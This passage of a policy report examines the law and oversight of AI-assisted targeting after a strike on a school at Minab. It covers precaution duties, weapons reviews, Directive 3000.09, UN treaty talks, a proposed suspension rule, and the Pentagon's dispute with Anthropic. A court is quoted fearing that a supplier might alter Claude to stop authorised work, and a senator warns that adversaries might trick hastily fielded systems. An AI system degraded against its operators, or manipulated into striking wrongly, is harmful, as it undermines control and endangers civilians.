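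To learn whether AI reduces harm in general, the Pentagon would also have to examine strikes that nobody has complained about. A strike on a wrongly listed house in a closed-off district may never become known, unlike a mistake that kills a hundred children. An independent team could draw 300 of the 13,000 targets in Iran at random and check whether each was what its record said. If 2 per cent of all the targets were wrong, the team should find about six errors in its sample, enough to distinguish that rate from 10 per cent but not from 1 per cent. It could then compare targets that software proposed with similar ones that people found, and count civilian deaths at both. The Pentagon has the target list and most of the imagery, while Airwars, Iranian officials and the families of the dead hold much of the evidence about who was killed.

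## Legal duties, weapons rules and contract limits on removing humans

The records of the Minab strike could also help settle whether the planners' checks before the launch were legally sufficient. The law of war requires attackers to find out what they are aiming at and who else they might hurt, whether software proposed the target or an analyst found it by hand.

### Duties that take time

The rule of distinction lets forces direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, so they need to know what a target is. A man with a rifle at a roadside may be a guerrilla or a farmer guarding goats. An analyst may have to watch him for an hour to tell which, because the two would look much the same in a single image.

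The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Suppose a loaded rocket launcher is beside a block of flats. Destroying it could save many lives, so the law may allow some risk to the residents, but the commander has to know roughly how many are at home and whether a smaller bomb would be enough. Software can estimate the blast in a second, but counting the residents may take hours of watching the building.

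Speed most directly affects the duty to take precautions. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting civilians in war, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and stop an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and customary law, which binds all states, includes such a duty too. The treaty places these duties on people but does not specify how much of the checking they may leave to software.

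### When the attacker chooses the pace

"Feasible" usually means practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A lack of time can therefore excuse a missing check. For example, a ship's crew with 30 seconds before a missile arrives can't send a drone for a second look, so the law doesn't require it.

The excuse is much weaker when the attacker created the shortage. The duty falls on planners as well as on the officer who approves the strike, so the law also covers the planners' timetable. If planners schedule 1,000 strikes for one day but provide enough reviewers for only 600, they can't treat the shortage as a circumstance of war, because they could have moved the other 400 strikes to the next day.

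A commander could answer that the pace has military value, because hitting radars and launchers together may protect pilots. But that hardly justifies rushing a strike on a building like the one at Minab. Although speed can make a check infeasible, an attacker who chose the pace should have to show what would have been lost by waiting to strike that particular target.

The international lawyers Taylor Woodcock and Jessica Dorsey explain on Opinio Juris that the legal test for commanders is whether they acted reasonably given what they knew or should have known. They worry that if high-tempo operations become normal, hurried checks may come to seem reasonable. They want to keep some friction in targeting because it gives people room to doubt.

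Better software could also raise the standard for checking targets. Once a program can compare every target record with public maps overnight, that check is clearly feasible, and a commander has less excuse for skipping it. A government that says AI makes its strikes more precise would find it hard to argue that it had no time to use AI to check targets.

Woodcock and Dorsey also argue that relying on information known to be outdated is reckless, and arguably not a genuine accident. This argument depends on who knew the information was outdated. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school reportedly never reached commanders, so the age warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed are better evidence of what they knew. The two lawyers also cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who said in a Sky documentary that staff were supposed to recheck developed targets every three to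 five years, but that records had gone years without review and the agency's leaders found this acceptable. If he is right, a slower first day would have fixed only part of the problem, because the checking had fallen behind long before the war.

### Reviewing software as a weapon

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state to determine whether international law would forbid the use of each new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether a crew can aim a new missile accurately enough to hit a barracks without hitting the town around it. The protocol binds Britain, while the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.

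Lawyers can disagree about whether decision-support software needs a weapons review. A narrow reading would exempt Maven because it launches no weapons and lawyers have already reviewed the bombs. A broad reading would require a review because software that helps determine where bombs fall is part of a method of warfare. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* makes the related argument that the Pentagon's definitions should count a software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

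The broad view is more convincing for targeting tools, but lawyers can't review every map and spreadsheet in a headquarters. A workable test would be whether a change in the program's output could change the target or the weapon. A program that ranks targets would meet this test, but one that books staff flights would not.

Legal review is harder when the model keeps changing. Suppose lawyers approve a targeting tool in March and the supplier replaces its language model in April, June and August. A full review of each version might take longer than the version stays in use, but without further review, the approval would apply to software no longer in use. Lawyers could instead approve the tool for stated tasks and a maximum error rate, then review it again when a new version exceeds that rate or commanders want to use it for another task. Moving from summarising reports to proposing targets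 should count as a new task even if the model stays the same.

Congress has so far legislated mainly about weapons. According to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in the AGORA database of AI laws, lawmakers have enacted provisions on legal reviews for lethal autonomous weapons. The section's title also refers to notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09, so Congress would presumably be told if the Pentagon waived the directive for a weapon. These provisions don't seem to cover software that only recommends targets.

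### What Directive 3000.09 requires

According to the Department of Defense, the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires that a weapon has performed well under realistic conditions and that the people who authorise or operate it follow the law of war. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". This flexibility lets the Pentagon apply one rule to very different weapons, but it would also make violations hard to prove.

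The exclusions in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* matter as much as the requirements:

| Example | Covered | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that selects and attacks targets by itself | Yes | autonomous weapon |
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | Yes | semi-autonomous weapon |
| Laser-guided bomb that an operator steers | No | manually guided munition |
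| Unarmed surveillance drone | No | unarmed platform |
| Software that attacks computer networks by itself | No | cyberspace capability |
| Software that recommends targets | No | not a weapon system |

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed Pentagon official says the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, has pointed out that its text does not require a human in the loop.

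President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. Public reporting does not show whether a new version was in force by December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. The White House wanted the update to fit a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but that policy also calls for rigorous testing and AI that people can monitor and correct.

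A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Pete Hegseth questioning whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He warned that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead an allied country to restrict American use of its bases or airspace, and that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an accident. These risks would matter even to a commander who cared only about winning. He also asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support software, which the 2023 directive does not cover.

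Some lawmakers want more precise rules in law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that would require human supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also require the Pentagon to track failures and near misses. A bill from Senator Chris Coons's office (U.S. Senate, 2026) applies its review to "supporting" AI capabilities as well as weapons. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The safeguards in the Senate draft would help a reviewer only if there were time to use them.

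### Britain and the UN talks

Britain's defence ministry opposes weapons that would operate without meaningful human involvement suited to the context. It set out this position alongside its 2022 AI strategy. Like the American word "appropriate", this wording lets officials decide how much involvement is enough. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about human control, citing secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the reliance on contractors or the safeguards.

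An international treaty could set a common rule, but governments have not agreed to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate for a binding treaty. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

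The conference instead told a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. It had urged states to act three days before the conference ended (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). After more than ten years of talks, an agreement to start drafting is some progress, but the states that blocked a treaty mandate this year can also block a binding text in 2028.

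The scope of the talks may matter as much as the legal form. UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A treaty that used this definition could leave out a targeting system if an officer approves everything it proposes. The ICRC asks for "meaningful human control", which would address such rubber-stamping better, provided the drafters explain what makes control meaningful.

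### A responsible person or a more accurate machine

Some people object to letting machines decide whether to kill, even where the law might allow it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". This can mean that somebody must be held responsible for a wrongful death, or that the decision to kill should belong to someone who understands what it means to take a life.

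The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued for the first idea in 2007. If a weapon is truly autonomous, its programmers may not have been able to foresee what it did and its commander may not have been able to control it, so blaming either could be unfair. Punishing the machine would be pointless. The Pentagon says responsibility rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". Investigators can use that rule to decide whom to investigate, but it doesn't make the blame fair. If an officer had 20 seconds and saw only a symbol on a map, the commander who set the pace and accepted the software's error rate deserves more of the blame.

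The second idea is about mercy as well as blame. A soldier may see that an enemy sentry is a frightened boy and choose not to shoot, even though the law permits it. Software built to find lawful targets would correctly identify the boy as a lawful target.

Supporters of automation reply that results matter more than whether a human makes the decision. If people attack the wrong target in three of every 100 strikes and a machine does so in one, the machine would make 20 fewer mistakes over 1,000 strikes. Anyone who insists on a human decision in such a case has to explain why it is worth the lives lost to those extra mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might follow the laws of war better than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger.

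Woodcock and Dorsey answer that people and AI systems produce the results together, so comparing one with the other is the wrong test. A detector that is right 99 per cent of the time may still lead to bad strikes if its users stop checking how old the underlying records are. The test would have to compare teams with and without the software, and measure how well they judge civilian harm as well as how well they identify targets. Ministries have not published such results for their targeting systems.

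The moral objection is strongest for weapons that select people and weakest when a ship's computer fires at an incoming missile, because the target is not a person and a delay could kill the crew. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous anti-personnel systems, and states could adopt such a ban without giving up automatic missile defence.

### The "any lawful use" dispute

Suppliers can also set limits through their contracts. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

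On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion for its account of what followed. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems presented a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

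The war with Iran began two days after the refusal, reportedly with Claude still in use inside Maven. Anthropic's limits evidently did not keep Claude out of targeting, presumably because officers still approved the strikes. The dispute was more about what the Pentagon might do next than what it was already doing.

The Pentagon's main reason was that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces can carry out. Emil Michael feared that troops would get used to a model and then find in an emergency that they could not use it. Amodei was concerned that the Pentagon could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones.

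Both sides had a point. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and an army can't plan around terms that might change during a war. But requiring only that uses be "lawful" sets a loose limit, because no US statute bans fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. The contract would have been firmer, but it would have protected people only while the Pentagon needed Claude, and Maven moved to other companies' models within months.

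The Pentagon could have dealt with the disagreement over terms by choosing another supplier. The risk label goes further by barring contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon on one, finding that it had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's use of the other by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

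On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued, among other things, that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree. News outlets had reported no decision by early December, so the September ruling still stood.

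Meanwhile, Trump's June memorandum had turned the Pentagon's position into a general policy. Agencies must prevent companies from disabling, degrading or materially changing an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. As The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out, a company therefore can't withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. The rule protects a crew whose software might otherwise stop during a battle. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault needs a fast way to get approval for a fix, and the memorandum does not set one out.

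### A pause and audit after grave civilian harm

Software engineers sometimes work with an "error budget". When a service fails more than an agreed amount, they stop releasing new versions until they have found and fixed the cause. Brian Hudson wants Congress to write a similar rule for AI-assisted targeting. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), he proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should lead to three things:

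1. a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions
2. an independent review of the data and the approval process
3. a public explanation of the system's role

The law already requires forces to call off an attack once they realise the target is civilian, but that duty applies only to that attack, not to the many later ones that rely on the same source. The ICRC has recommended retesting or suspending military AI systems when concerns about reliability or legality arise. Hudson would make suspension automatic, so that commanders could not keep postponing it during a campaign.

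The main difficulty is deciding what to pause. According to Hudson, Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran, so suspending it everywhere would have disrupted the whole campaign. Suspending it might not have made the next strike safer either, because the wrong entry for the Minab school was in an older database. Planners working without Maven could have used the same entry with fewer tools to check it.

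A pause would therefore do more good if it covered only the strikes that the suspected fault could affect, instead of the whole system. After Minab, commanders could have held back strikes on fixed buildings whose records nobody had checked for five years. Suppose 360 of the following week's 2,400 targets were in that group and each took two hours to recheck. Eighteen analysts could finish the work in a 40-hour week, while strikes on the other 2,040 targets went ahead.

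An enemy might invent civilian deaths, or move launchers next to schools, to trigger a pause. Someone outside the command responsible for the strike should therefore judge the evidence within a fixed time, perhaps 48 hours, and the rule should exempt defence against incoming missiles. Congress would also have to define "grave". A threshold based only on the military's count of deaths would give commanders a reason to undercount, so the reviewer should also accept evidence from hospitals and independent investigators.

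The Pentagon's prompt account of its 2021 Kabul strike showed that secrecy need not prevent a public explanation. Reviewers could explain that a record was out of date without revealing how spies or satellites had collected the rest of the file. If Congress also adopted the Senate committee's plan to track near misses, reviewers could see whether the same fault had already appeared in strikes that killed no civilians.
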